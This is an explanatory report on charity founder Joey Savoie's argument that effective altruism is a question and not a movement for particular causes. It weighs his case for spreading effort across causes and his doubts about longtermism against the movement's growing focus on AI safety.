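# Joey Savoie on effective altruism as a method rather than a movement for particular causes

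## Joey Savoie and the effective altruism movement

Joey Savoie is a charity founder who argues that effective altruism (EA) is the question of how to do the most good with the resources one has, and that the movement should not become identified with one answer. EA is the project and social movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and pursue the best ways of helping others. Savoie co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, now called Ambitious Impact, an incubator that helps people start new charities. Much of the movement's money today goes to protecting the long-run future, particularly from the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Savoie thinks the reasoning behind that choice is weaker than its supporters believe. Supporters can reply that people ask a question in order to answer it, and that if reducing the risks from AI really does more good than anything else, a movement that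 declines to say so is failing at its purpose.

### The terms of the dispute

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit* describes effective altruism as both a field of research into which problems matter most and how best to solve them, and a practical movement whose members act on the findings. The Centre says some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others do with the same resources. The usual example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bed nets in sub-Saharan Africa. Even a hostile article, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), concedes that the foundation is hard to fault compared with many of its competitors.

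A cause area is a broad problem that people can work on, such as global health, farmed animal welfare or AI safety. One area can include many projects. In farmed animal welfare, for instance, Charity Entrepreneurship's *Trustees' Annual Report* (2025) lists a proposal for cage-free campaigns in the Middle East and another for reducing bone fractures in hens.

Cause neutrality means choosing between cause areas by how much good one can do in each, with no prior commitment to any of them. Savoie's own career is an example. According to Devex's *Can this movement get more donors to maximize their impact*, he was working in education reform when he applied effective altruist principles to his work, and he left to start a charity that sends parents vaccination reminders. Someone with a fixed commitment to education would have looked for the best project within that field instead.

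Near-term causes have benefits that come soon and are usually measurable. Examples include malaria nets and vitamin A supplements for young children. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) puts the number of lives saved through the charity evaluator GiveWell at about 340,000, most of them those of young children in poor countries.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, often because so many people may live in it. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Savoie for Clearer Thinking's *Should you become a charity entrepreneur?* (2023), explained the basic argument that people in the far future matter although they do not exist yet, and that there will probably be vast numbers of them if humanity survives. On this argument, even slightly raising the chance that humanity survives or flourishes has enormous expected value, because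 the small change in probability is multiplied by the number of lives. Longtermist work includes efforts to stop an engineered pandemic from causing human extinction.

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Olvera gives examples that sound quite ordinary, such as studying how models work and when they break, logging AI failures, and mapping cyberattacks. Longtermism was one early reason for this work, but a longtermist may work on pandemics and ignore AI, and someone unconcerned with the far future may work on AI safety to protect people alive now. Olvera writes that many of the field's newer recruits come because they care about AI and its risks, not because of effective altruism. This makes "near-term" and "long-term" rather loose labels for the two sides, though both sides use them.

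### Savoie's career in charity

Savoie started by raising money for charities that other people had founded. Charity Entrepreneurship's *How Did It All Start?* (2021) says that he and Kat Woods founded Charity Science in the movement's early days, and that its fundraising arm raised almost $400,000 for charities that evaluators already rated highly. The staff then came to think that they could do more by founding an equally good charity, which would help people directly and might also attract new donors. They spent six months on research, visiting countries and working out the cost-effectiveness of different ideas. Their top idea was to text parents in India when a child's vaccination was due, and they founded Charity Science Health to do it.

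GiveWell followed the project from the beginning, and published notes of a conversation in July 2016, when Savoie's team was still only considering the Indian programme (GiveWell 2016). That November the foundation Good Ventures, with input from GiveWell, granted $200,000 towards the first year's work (Open Philanthropy, *Charity Science*, 2017), in the hope that the charity might one day become one of GiveWell's top charities. In May 2019 GiveWell abandoned that aim and decided to end its support. It then recommended a final grant of $214,425 to cover costs while the charity looked for other funding (GiveWell 2019). The next year Charity Science Health merged with Suvita, another group that promotes childhood vaccination in India. Suvita had also come out of Savoie's incubator, in 2019 (GiveWell, *Suvita*, 2023).

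An outside evaluator had thus backed the charity, monitored it and withdrawn its support in under three years. Projects that aim to make a distant catastrophe less likely rarely get such clear feedback, and Savoie told Greenberg that this worried him. He said that good feedback helps people catch mistakes early, and that without any, mistakes pile up until something crashes.

The incubator grew out of a side project. A reader of the team's research wanted to pursue one of the ideas it had left unused. Savoie urged him to start his own organisation, and the team gave him $30,000 and an hour of mentoring a week. He founded Fortify Health, which adds iron to flour to prevent anaemia. Savoie and Karolina Sarek, who had researched the cost-effectiveness of charities, then turned Charity Entrepreneurship into a full organisation, which ran its first formal programme in 2019. Savoie compares it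 to Y Combinator, the American start-up accelerator. Over two months, the staff pair up co-founders, train them, and help them choose an idea and find a first grant. The new charity is then independent.

The organisation has called itself Ambitious Impact, or AIM, since February 2024, though its registered name is still Charity Entrepreneurship. Its researchers move from one cause area to another, and in the year to March 2025 they recommended twelve ideas for new charities. Three were about animal welfare and nine about human well-being, on subjects such as lead exposure, schooling and lung disease. Two groups of founders went through the main programme that year and launched nine organisations.

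In March 2025 Savoie announced on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that he would step down as chief executive of AIM after about seven years. He gave three main reasons: AIM was stable, his "counterfactual impact" had changed the calculation, and he had weighed how well he suited the job of chief executive against how well he suited that of founder. Counterfactual impact is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them, and a founder's can shrink once others are able to run the organisation. AIM (2025) reported that the board considered over 100 applications and chose Samantha Kagel, who had been chief programs officer for a year and a half. She took over on 1 December 2025.

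Savoie has stayed on as a trustee. Charity Entrepreneurship's *About CE* also lists him as co-founder of a newer organisation, Elevate Philanthropy. In *My Career Plan*, a post about its launch, Savoie wrote that he had lined up a run of month-long projects before going public. He estimated that each would do more good than his next best option, founding a business and giving away the proceeds. A reader asked how he had made the estimate and whether he had quantified it in terms of donations to GiveWell's top charities. Savoie also writes a Substack newsletter, *Measured Life*, about what Reletter's listing calls "good enough" answers to questions about life and philanthropy. The newsletters he recommends there include one on farm animal welfare and one on global development.

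### How longtermism and AI safety gained ground

Most effective altruists trace their ideas to a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, published during a famine in Bangladesh. In its central example, retold by Levov (2026) in *Getting Good*, a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though he will muddy his clothes. Singer argued that people in rich countries are in much the same position towards strangers dying far away.

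GiveWell, one of the movement's first organisations, began in 2007 after a group of friends in finance could not get good data on which charities worked. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a large part of their income to effective charities, followed in Oxford in 2009. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, when the founders of Giving What We Can and the careers service 80,000 Hours needed an umbrella body for the two, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history* page.

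Some effective altruists were also concerned with the far future early on. EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* points to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that delay in developing technology could prevent an astronomical number of happy future lives. Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis on the importance of shaping the far future came out in 2013. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and drew many effective altruists to AI safety. Charity Science helped run the first survey of the movement that year. Of those surveyed, 71% supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported at least one of three long-term options: the far future, AI risk or existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-run prospects. Longtermism therefore already had wide support when the movement was still best known for malaria nets, though the figures do not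 show which cause people put first, because respondents could choose several.

The share of members who prioritized long-term causes grew only slightly over the following years, according to the same history, although 22% of respondents in 2019 said they had switched to such causes since joining. Funding shifted more than opinion did. Before 2014, GiveWell funded only global health and development. From about that year, Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, put growing sums into reducing existential risk. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) then brought the case for long-term causes to a wider public. By 2022, longtermism and existential risk received 34.3% of the movement's funding.

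Late that year the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and prosecutors accused its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been a respected figure in the movement, and his foundation had been one of the funders that put the long-term future first. The movement lost a large source of money, but the trend did not reverse. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and Jacobin reports that in 2025 it gave nearly $490 million of roughly $840 million (about 58%) to long-term and existential risk, most of it for AI safety. Global health and development got about $150 million (18%). These percentages cover only one grant-maker, though the dominant one, and leave out what other donors give on GiveWell's advice, so they are not directly comparable with the 2022 figure for the whole movement. Still, a few large funders can change where a movement's money goes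 much faster than its members change their views.

### Where Savoie stands

In the Clearer Thinking interview of April 2023, a few months after FTX collapsed, Savoie said that in many ways he was "more like the classic EA camp". He meant people who work on animals, poverty and other near-term problems where evidence is available and results are measurable. He also associated the camp with frugality and more conventional moral norms. When Greenberg observed that the movement had been shifting towards longtermist causes, Savoie called this "a worrying trend".

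Savoie said that most of his concerns with longtermism were about evidence and argument. He agreed that people in the far future matter ("I totally think they do"), so the disagreement is mainly over how well anyone can predict and change what happens to them. He also wanted the movement to stay open to new causes, longtermist or not.

His position gives him a stake in the outcome. For years he ran an incubator that works mostly on health, poverty and animals. He still helps to govern it, and three of its other five trustees have roles in animal welfare organisations. It recruits founders through the EA Forum and at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's conference series. If newcomers there hear mainly about AI, fewer are likely to apply to start a charity for farmed fish or for children with lead poisoning. People whose salaries come from AI safety grants have the opposite interest,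 and who is right doesn't depend on either interest. But Savoie's stake is a reason to check his harsher judgements, such as his remark that "a lot of the assumptions don't hold" in the case for longtermism, against the arguments he gives for them. His agreement that future people matter needs less checking, because it helps the other side.

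## Effective altruism as a question rather than an answer

In the 2023 Clearer Thinking interview, Greenberg wondered why effective altruism exists as a separate movement, since anyone who wants to improve the world presumably wants to do it well, and plenty of groups already use evidence. Savoie replied that almost everyone, including communists, would agree with the one-sentence version of effective altruism, which is to do as much good as you can with the resources you have. Communists think communism is the best thing for the world, based on different assumptions about evidence and perhaps about what the best world looks like.

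Savoie thought effective altruism was different because it is "closer to a question than an answer". He saw communism as an answer to how to do the most good, and environmental activism as a looser answer because it only picks out a broad area. A communist who comes to believe in libertarianism has to leave and join the libertarians, but effective altruists could in theory take up a new cause together and still be effective altruists. Savoie thought this "a lot more probable" than all of communism switching to another political system.

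### What the test supports

Three claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that the term "effective altruism" names a question, and no cause is part of its definition. The second is that members of the movement do change causes when they meet better arguments. The third is that the movement should stay open to many causes and avoid becoming identified with any of them.

Savoie's test is most useful for working out what "effective altruist" means. Suppose a woman who raises money for malaria nets comes to think that farmed hens need her help more. Nobody would say she had stopped being an effective altruist, so supporting malaria nets can't be part of what the term means. The comparison with communism is a little unfair, though. A communist can give up union organising for electoral politics and remain a communist, because only the means have changed. For an effective altruist, the equivalent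 of turning libertarian would be deciding that she owes far more to her neighbours than to strangers abroad, or that it is wrong to rank causes at all. She would probably leave effective altruism too. So effective altruists also have commitments they can't drop, but these are more general than a communist's and leave more room to change causes.

In the 2019 survey of the movement, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 42% of effective altruists had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty. A survey of members misses anyone who changed their mind and left, so it can't show how often that happens. Still, many people changed cause and stayed, as Savoie's test would suggest.

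The movement's largest funder has also turned from global health towards AI. This trend worries Savoie, even though it is some of the best evidence that effective altruism can change its answer.

The test doesn't support the claim about how the movement should behave, because people can be willing to change their minds and still put all their effort into one cause for now. Reasons for spreading effort across causes have to come from elsewhere, such as doubt about the moral assumptions behind each choice.

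### Toner's essay and the reply that it is an ideology

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner made the same argument years earlier, in *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* (2014). She wrote that secularists, feminists and libertarians each have an answer to a question (secularists, for example, think the church should play no role in government), while effective altruists are still asking theirs. Toner thought they should therefore avoid calling themselves "effective altruists", which sounds like a boast about doing good well, and should treat their favourite causes as best guesses. When a newcomer cares about a different cause, she thought effective altruists should ask about it and say honestly that they would like to be persuaded.

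One reader objected that the question comes with a method: treating everyone as roughly equally important, comparing all options with an open mind, being humble about one's conclusions, and using evidence and reason. Toner agreed and said a rewritten version would include these points. She had meant to change the term's connotations, not to define it formally. A later reviewer thought the essay described what the movement aspires to be more than what it is. On that reading, the essay is mostly about how the movement should behave, so showing that members fall short doesn't refute it.

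Critics have replied that effective altruism is still an ideology, meaning a set of beliefs that leads people to ask certain questions, use certain methods and take certain answers seriously. Asking how to do the most good already assumes that one can compare the good done in different causes and that producing as much of it as possible matters most. A follower of virtue ethics might instead ask what a good person would do about factory farming, and a Marxist might ask which social systems cause the most suffering and how to dismantle them. Effective altruists also rely heavily on experiments, mathematical models and abstract philosophy, and much less on history or ethnography.

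The critics' best evidence is about which causes effective altruists seriously consider. The usual case for AI safety is that experts think the danger is plausible, the harm could be enormous and few people work on it. One can make much the same argument for research into which religion, if any, is true. Some very able philosophers are believers, many religions threaten unbelievers with endless suffering, and hardly anyone studies the evidence systematically. That argument may fail, but the critics complained in 2019 that effective altruists had never examined it closely enough to find out.

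Savoie concedes much of this. He told Greenberg that effective altruism comes with an implicit ethical assumption and an implicit epistemic one, about how to handle evidence. He also agreed that effective altruists lean consequentialist, meaning that they judge acts by their results. Greenberg thought nearly all the effective altruists he had met were utilitarians, consequentialists who judge results by happiness and suffering. Savoie saw more variety. He said that some members care most about reducing suffering and others about fairness, and that the movement includes several religious groups and a range of political opinions. He wished the range of values were wider still. His remaining claim is the fairly modest one that effective altruists share many assumptions, but that those assumptions don't settle which cause to choose.

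### The search for "Cause X"

In *Cause X guide*, Savoie (2019) tried to put that openness into practice. He counted four established cause areas: global poverty, factory-farmed animals, existential risk from AI, and "EA meta", or work that supports the other causes, such as building the movement. "Cause X" is a cause that effective altruists neglect but that matters at least as much as those four. Savoie thought finding one should be among the movement's biggest goals, partly because effective altruists had often reviewed causes unsystematically.

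For the big disputes between established causes, Savoie compiled readings on both sides, such as arguments for putting animals before humans and arguments for the reverse. He then listed fifteen new candidate causes. Five came from the top ten causes in the movement's survey, five had backing from at least two major organisations in the movement, and five had earned 50 or more upvotes on the EA Forum. They included mental health, climate change, nuclear war, immigration reform, invertebrates and coal fires.

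This way of choosing has explicit rules, but it is rather conservative. All three sources measure what effective altruists already like, so research into religion could not have made the list until it had gained a following, however good the case for it. One reader pointed out that William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had used "Cause X" to mean a moral problem that people haven't even conceived of yet. The reader thought only two of the fifteen would meet that standard: invertebrates and "moral circle expansion" (getting people to care about more kinds of beings).

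A year earlier, in *How to get a new cause into EA*, Savoie (2018) wrote that he often heard people worry that it was too hard for new causes to gain acceptance. He partly blamed presentation, because he rarely saw anyone pitch a new cause in the way most likely to make effective altruists take it seriously. Mental health is an example of a new cause that has gained partial acceptance. Savoie credited writing about Cause X with influencing Charity Entrepreneurship's decision to work on it, but it has done less well among effective altruists generally. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that only 19% of respondents to the 2024 survey gave it top or near-top priority, fewer than for any other cause, though 67% thought it should get between "some" and "significant" resources.

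### When the question has an answer

Effective altruists who concentrate on AI can say that they asked the question honestly and this was their answer. The careers service 80,000 Hours defends its change of direction this way in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. The service had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016 but still advised people on many others. In 2025 it decided to put its new effort into AI and do little or no research on other careers, while keeping its old articles online. Its staff thought that companies might well build AGI within a decade, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was still time to influence the outcome before laws and norms settled. 80,000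 Hours says that its goal is still "cause-impartial" and that its values have not changed. It admits to "taking a bet", but argues that anyone who tries to do the most good has to choose what not to work on.

80,000 Hours has kept its strategy even though one of the premises has shifted. The announcement originally referred to AGI by 2030, and the organisation now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before. Keeping the strategy may well be reasonable, since 2035 is also close. But the organisation also has a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course, and it has named only broad kinds of evidence that might lead it to do so, such as news about where AI is heading.

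In *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a worried effective altruist objects that 80,000 Hours has in effect declared its comparison of causes finished, though this used to be its central task. The critic adds that someone with a strong drive to help animals might do more good by doing so than by moving to AI. Staff at 80,000 Hours have answered that the analysis is far from finished. They still argue about whether the most urgent problem is AI that pursues the wrong goals, people who use AI to seize power, or the rights and welfare of AI systems. They add that an organisation always needs a target more concrete than "the good", and that theirs used to be career changes.

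Both answers are fair, but every problem in that argument is about AI. When 80,000 Hours decides what to work on, it now asks how much the work would "help make AI go better". That is a real question, but it is much narrower than the one Toner had in mind.

The Centre for Effective Altruism has kept to the broad version. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, its new chief executive, Zach Robinson, wrote that effective altruism "is bigger than any one cause area" and that its value lies in asking how best to help others and in the tools it gives people for answering. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo posted in October 2025, MacAskill (2025) strongly agrees with putting principles first but warns that "principles-first" language can be a cover for promoting the classic mix of causes. He argues that effective altruists who really put principles first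 should change their priorities when the world changes as much as it has.

MacAskill wants the movement to help society through the arrival of AGI. Beyond AI safety, he would have it work on the character and welfare of AI systems, the concentration of power, and the governance of space. He suggests that perhaps 15% of effective altruists should work mainly outside the classic causes for now, rising to 30% or more, while others continue with global health, animals, AI safety and biological risks.

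MacAskill also draws a comparison with Y Combinator, the model for Savoie's incubator. Y Combinator will back a company in any industry if it expects the company to make enough money. MacAskill believes that about 90% of its recent companies work on AI, though the only source he could find put the share at over 50% in early 2024. An investor that doesn't favour any industry can therefore still invest mostly in one. MacAskill adds that it would be a mistake for everyone in the movement to focus entirely on AI.

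MacAskill's warning is awkward for Savoie, who places himself in the "classic" camp and also likes to talk in terms of questions and answers. In Savoie's favour, he was looking for neglected causes six years before the memo, and his incubator still moves from one area to another. But if he welcomed new causes only when they were as measurable as malaria nets, MacAskill's suspicion would have some merit.

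### How people reached the answer

Savoie could reply that it matters how people came to think AI is the top priority. This reply is reconstructed from a 2022 forum post and the 2023 interview, both of which came before 80,000 Hours changed its strategy.

Savoie (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, writes that he often meets deeply involved effective altruists who have taken their choice of cause or career from others without investigating it themselves. He does not object to deference itself. His first example, John, has read one book, has a settled career, and gives 10% of his income to charities that GiveWell recommends. Savoie thinks this is the ideal choice for someone with so little time. His second example, Sally, has led a university group, works for an organisation in the movement, and knows of unusual opportunities that most people have missed. Savoie calls it a real loss when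 she looks into a couple of them but then splits her donation evenly between the movement's main funds, assuming the grant-makers know better.

Savoie thinks people should defer less as they learn more, especially on questions that depend on values. GiveWell can tell a donor a lot about which charities prevent malaria deaths, but it is much less sure how to weigh a saved life against a higher income. Savoie suggests that anyone who has spent a year or two in the movement and read three books should investigate for themselves which cause is best. They should read the original arguments and the best critiques, because asking the leader of their local group would still be deferring.

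This affects how strongly the movement's agreement about AI counts as evidence. Agreement among fifty people who choose AI safety is strong evidence when each has worked through the arguments and objections, but little more than one opinion when forty-nine of them are trusting the fiftieth. In the second case, the movement will seem to have answered its question though hardly anyone has thought it through. When Greenberg asked in the interview for one piece of advice for effective altruists in general, Savoie said "defer less". He thought too many people followed a few prominent thinkers, and admitted that he benefits from this as one of the people they follow.

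Stefan Schubert, a longtermist, took the opposite view in the comments on the 2022 post. He argued that people generally trust their own beliefs too much, so effective altruists probably still defer too little. He thought those working on less effective projects would do more good if they moved closer to the movement's consensus, but acknowledged that readers who reject his priorities might not accept this. Savoie answered that people assume "more careful, broad-based cause consideration has been done than really has". He added that research institutes hire people who already hold certain views, so the hours these researchers spend on a subject are weaker evidence than they seem.

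To show that defying the consensus can pay off, Savoie named two organisations that experienced people had advised against, Charity Entrepreneurship and FTX. Five months later FTX was bankrupt, and by the time of the interview he was using it as his main example of the danger of following a few leaders. The example supports both deferring to others and thinking independently, because the people who had advised against FTX were right, and so were those who later declined to take its founder's word for things.

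The 2019 survey offers some evidence on AI in particular. Rethink Priorities found that more involved effective altruists tended to favour long-term causes more, and global poverty less, than less involved ones did. Schubert could say that the more involved had thought about the causes for longer, while Savoie could say that they had spent longer among people who already favoured long-term causes, or that those who disagreed had drifted away. The researchers warned against reading too much into the link.

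80,000 Hours has published its reasons and invited criticism, so the charge of deference applies more to some of its readers than to its staff. Someone who came to AI safety by copying a friend may still have picked the right cause. To show that AI safety is the wrong cause, Savoie needs objections to the arguments for it.

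## Why Savoie spreads effort across causes and doubts the case for longtermism

Savoie gives several reasons for spreading money and people across causes that don't depend on his view of longtermism. He separately objects to the argument that the far future is more important than everything else. He needs both, because the reasons for spreading effort are weak if one cause might be thousands of times better than the rest.

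### Trade-offs that are hard to settle

When Greenberg asked why the incubator doesn't just pick the best cause, Savoie told Clearer Thinking that his team is "quite modest" about the hardest comparisons. Whether to help animals or humans depends partly on ethics, such as how much a cow matters compared with a person. It also depends on how much to trust limited evidence, since researchers have run many randomised trials on helping people and very few on helping cows.

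Plausible answers can differ greatly. A commenter on Savoie's *My Career Plan* gave the example of a shrimp's "welfare range", roughly the gap between the best and worst it can feel. An estimate in a book by the philosopher Bob Fischer puts it at 8% of a human's. The commenter thought one millionth was also reasonable, because that is the ratio of shrimp to human neurons. These figures differ by a factor of 80,000, so a shrimp charity that looks 1,000 times better than a health charity on the higher figure looks 80 times worse on the lower one.

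Choosing between poverty and mental health raises a similar problem, even though both causes concern humans. Health economists often count disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health, weighted by how bad the condition is. Other researchers ask people how happy or satisfied they are. Savoie thought the choice between the two causes could depend on which measure someone trusts, and that many people don't realize they are assuming one measure is right.

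But this kind of uncertainty alone doesn't justify splitting the money. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Someone who thinks the two shrimp figures are equally likely gets an average of about 4%, which still makes the shrimp charity look about 500 times better. Greenberg raised this objection in general terms, saying that some people think you should put everything into one cause if its expected value is even slightly higher.

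### Diminishing returns

Savoie answered that returns fall off faster than people imagine. He described a funder with $100 million who decides that mental health is the best cause. The first $10 million would do much more good per dollar than the next $90 million, so mental health needs a larger and larger advantage over every other cause to deserve each further grant.

He thought the main reason was a shortage of talent. In his view, good people run out faster than good ideas, so a funder who has already backed the most able people interested in a cause ends up paying for mediocre projects. Answering EA Forum readers' questions in *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie* (2025), he also wrote that charities worry far too much about funding and too little about talent, and that the choice of co-founders predicts a new charity's success better than anything else the incubator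 can track.

Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between causes A and B (an example invented for this report, not Savoie's). Spending $x million on A produces 24√x units of good, and spending $y million on B produces 20√y, so each extra million adds less than the one before. In either cause, the first $10 million does about four times as much good per dollar as the next $90 million.

A is better than B at every level of spending, so a funder who backs only the better cause gives A the whole $100 million and gets 24 × √100 = 240 units. But the last million spent on A adds only about 1.2 units, while the first million spent on B would add 20. The funder should move money from A to B until an extra dollar does equal good in both, which happens when 12/√x = 10/√y. The best split, about $59 million for A and $41 million for B, produces about 312 units. An even split produces 311, so a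 funder who isn't sure which cause is better loses very little with a rough split.

But the same rule gives nearly all the money to one cause when it is far better than the other, because the ratio between the two budgets is the square of the ratio between the causes. A cause that is 10 times better gets 99%, and one that is 100 times better gets 99.99%, which leaves about $10,000 out of $100 million for the other. Someone who thinks trillions of future lives are at stake can therefore accept everything Savoie says about diminishing returns and still spend nearly all the money on protecting them.

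Savoie could answer that a real cause may run out of capable people well before it uses $100 million. That is a good reason not to spend the money badly, but the funder could save some of it or pay to train more people. Training takes years, so the shortage limits how fast a cause can grow more than how large it should eventually become.

### Rotating causes at the incubator

The incubator faces diminishing returns because it needs new founders and ideas every year. Savoie told Greenberg that if it launched only mental health charities, five at a time, it would be down to roughly the 20th best idea within about three years. That idea would have to compete with the best idea in some other cause. Even someone who thinks factory farming is a more important problem than poverty might prefer the best poverty charity to the tenth best animal charity.

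Charity Entrepreneurship's *Why focus on animals* (2018) lists "the benefits of cause rotation" among the reasons for moving from poverty to animals. The organisation later worked on mental health, family planning and health policy. In 2021 it extended its research to projects that support effective altruism itself, as *Why EA meta, and the top 3 charity ideas in the space* (Savoie and Agarwalla, 2021) explained. The summer 2023 programme covered biosecurity and global health, according to *Habiba's Shortform*, a post by Habiba, who was leaving 80,000 Hours to join it. The incubator planned three rounds for 2026, including one on improving philanthropy. Ambitious Impact has announced its first round for animals only, starting in February 2027. More than 50 charities have been launched so far, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Impact Review*.

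Charity Entrepreneurship rotates between causes, but *How CE Selects Cause Areas* explains that if the team researches a new cause and finds nothing as good as its top ideas in global health and animal welfare, it recommends nothing. The team admits that such comparisons often depend on judgements about which reasonable experts would disagree. It tries to make those judgements clear and leaves them to the founders.

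Savoie wants individual charities to specialise. He argued that a charity running only the best of 25 programmes will outperform a large one running all 25. This doesn't count against a movement with many causes, because a single charity is usually too small to use up the best opportunities in its field. The same is true of most individuals, and Savoie saw some benefit in choosing one cause for a long career. A funder with $100 million has less reason to specialise because its own spending can use up the best opportunities.

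For large funders, Savoie was "quite sympathetic" to worldview diversification, which means dividing resources among several plausible sets of moral and factual assumptions instead of backing only the most likely one. A funder might set aside one budget on the assumption that animals matter a great deal and another on the assumption that they don't, then look for the best grants within each. It wouldn't have to settle whether a shrimp counts for 8% of a human or a millionth, though it would still have to decide how large each budget should be.

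### The moral parliament

Greenberg asked whether Savoie would put everything into one cause if returns didn't diminish. Savoie said no, because he also believes in a degree of moral pluralism. He described a "moral parliament" in which ethical views hold seats in proportion to one's confidence in them. The view with the most seats usually prevails, but often a very small concession to the others would benefit them greatly.

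His example was a cow that lives happily on a farm and would never have existed if nobody wanted to eat it. A classical utilitarian might approve of eating the cow, since its happy life adds to the total. Someone who follows a rule against killing would object. Savoie might give that rule only a few seats, but its supporters care so much that they would give up votes on many other issues to save the cow. Handing out bed nets or protecting children from lead looks good to almost every party.

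A parliament like this gives minority views a claim on the budget, which diminishing returns can't do. But it doesn't favour near-term causes, because longtermists in the parliament would behave much like the opponents of killing, trading their votes on everything else for money to protect the future. If anything, the parliament is a reason to fund some longtermist work even if one doubts longtermism.

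Savoie's own disagreement with longtermists is mostly about evidence, and more seats for other moral views won't resolve it.

### What expected value can prove

The basic argument for longtermism is that so many people may live in the future that even a tiny change in the chance that humanity survives or flourishes matters enormously in expectation. Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity avoids extinction, and a €5.5 million project lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. The project saves 10,000 lives in expectation. A reader who questioned Savoie in the Ambitious Impact session put the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at about €5,500, so the same money would save about 1,000 people through nets. The extinction project looks ten times better. If it lowers the chance by only one in 10 billion, it saves 100 lives in expectation and looks ten times worse. No experiment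 could show which probability is right.

Longtermists can fairly reply that the guess might be too low as well as too high. Many people who work on AI safety think the chance of a catastrophe is several percent or more, far above one in 100 million. But even if the risk is large, a given project may not reduce it by much, and Savoie's doubts apply here too. He asked how confident anyone can be of changing a narrow set of distant outcomes, and how well people have done when they tried to affect the future.

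Greenberg's doubt was more theoretical. He thought the case for maximising expected value was very strong when someone makes many small bets, cares about only one thing, such as money, and knows the real probabilities. He thought it was much weaker when the bets are huge and the probabilities are "just numbers I made up". He recalled an interview in which Sam Bankman-Fried accepted a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. The expected value of that bet is 1.02 worlds, slightly more than the one we have. Taking it ten times would raise the expected value to about 1.22 worlds, but the chance that any world was left would be about one in 840.

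### Savoie's several tools

Savoie treats expected value as one tool among several. He suggested using three: an expected-value estimate, the wisdom of experts, and a model that scores an option on several factors. The model adds the scores instead of multiplying them, so one huge number can't outweigh everything else. He thinks an option should look good on at least 80% of the tools.

With three tools, the 80% rule requires a project to pass all three, because two out of three is only 67%. This makes the rule much stricter than it sounds. Savoie has said that experienced people advised against starting Charity Entrepreneurship, so the rule might well have stopped him from founding it. One journalist who attended the movement's 2015 conference dismissed its concern with AI partly because mainstream computer scientists and insurers seemed unworried. He has since written that he was plainly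 wrong, and that those institutions were worse at prediction than he had thought. A funder who required a project to pass four out of five tools would also meet the 80% threshold, and could overrule a mistaken expert consensus.

By September 2025 Savoie was putting the point more gently. A reader asked what he would do if expected value strongly favoured one cause but his other tools didn't support it. Savoie replied that he "would not trade off 'true' EV", but that people usually have only a model of it. He said he was comfortable with risk but discounted models for uncertainty, because dramatic estimates tend to move closer to no effect as evidence improves.

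Statisticians have a standard way to make such a discount. Suppose past projects did 1 unit of good on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a new project has an estimate of 5 units with a standard error of 1. If both follow a bell curve, the estimate gets a weight of 1² / (1² + 1²), or one half, so the best guess is 3 units. Now take a speculative project with an estimate of 1,000 units and a standard error of 1,000. Its estimate gets a weight of about one in a million, so the best guess is only 1.001 units. The modest but well-supported project wins easily. (These numbers are also the author's.)

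The bell curve matters because it practically rules out a project 1,000 times better than average. Effective altruists tend to believe that such projects exist, and the Centre for Effective Altruism makes the same claim about charities. If a few projects are that good, extreme estimates should be discounted less. Savoie's principle still holds, but how much it counts against longtermism depends on how rare one thinks such projects are.

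### Setting an evidentiary threshold

In 2023 Savoie went further than a discount and said he had an "evidentiary threshold" that things must pass "before they are counted as anything". He said many arguments fail it "regardless of the EV at the end of the tunnel". This does answer the argument from astronomical stakes, because an argument below the threshold counts for nothing however many future lives someone adds to the calculation.

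It may also rule out dangers that are real but hard to measure. Nobody can run a trial on human extinction, and a track record would come too late to help. Discussing *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* in January 2026, the philosopher Richard Y Chappell argued that other things count as evidence. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, was especially likely to arrive in a decade when AI had already surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts took the possibility seriously. The post concludes that when the stakes are this high, uncertainty is a reason for caution and more research. A threshold that ignored surprising progress and expert concern would exclude kinds of evidence people rely on in ordinary life.

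Others want a standard of evidence closer to Savoie's. The post *Beware of non evidence based argumentation* (2026) applies the usual standard of evidence-based policy to forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon, and criticises them for relying on stories and improvised models. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for critics to answer. They work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the debate. Still, it is reasonable to ask people who predict a catastrophe what they would expect to see if they were wrong. One commenter thought it unfair to insist that only empirical evidence counts, but a prediction can be tested without a randomised trial.

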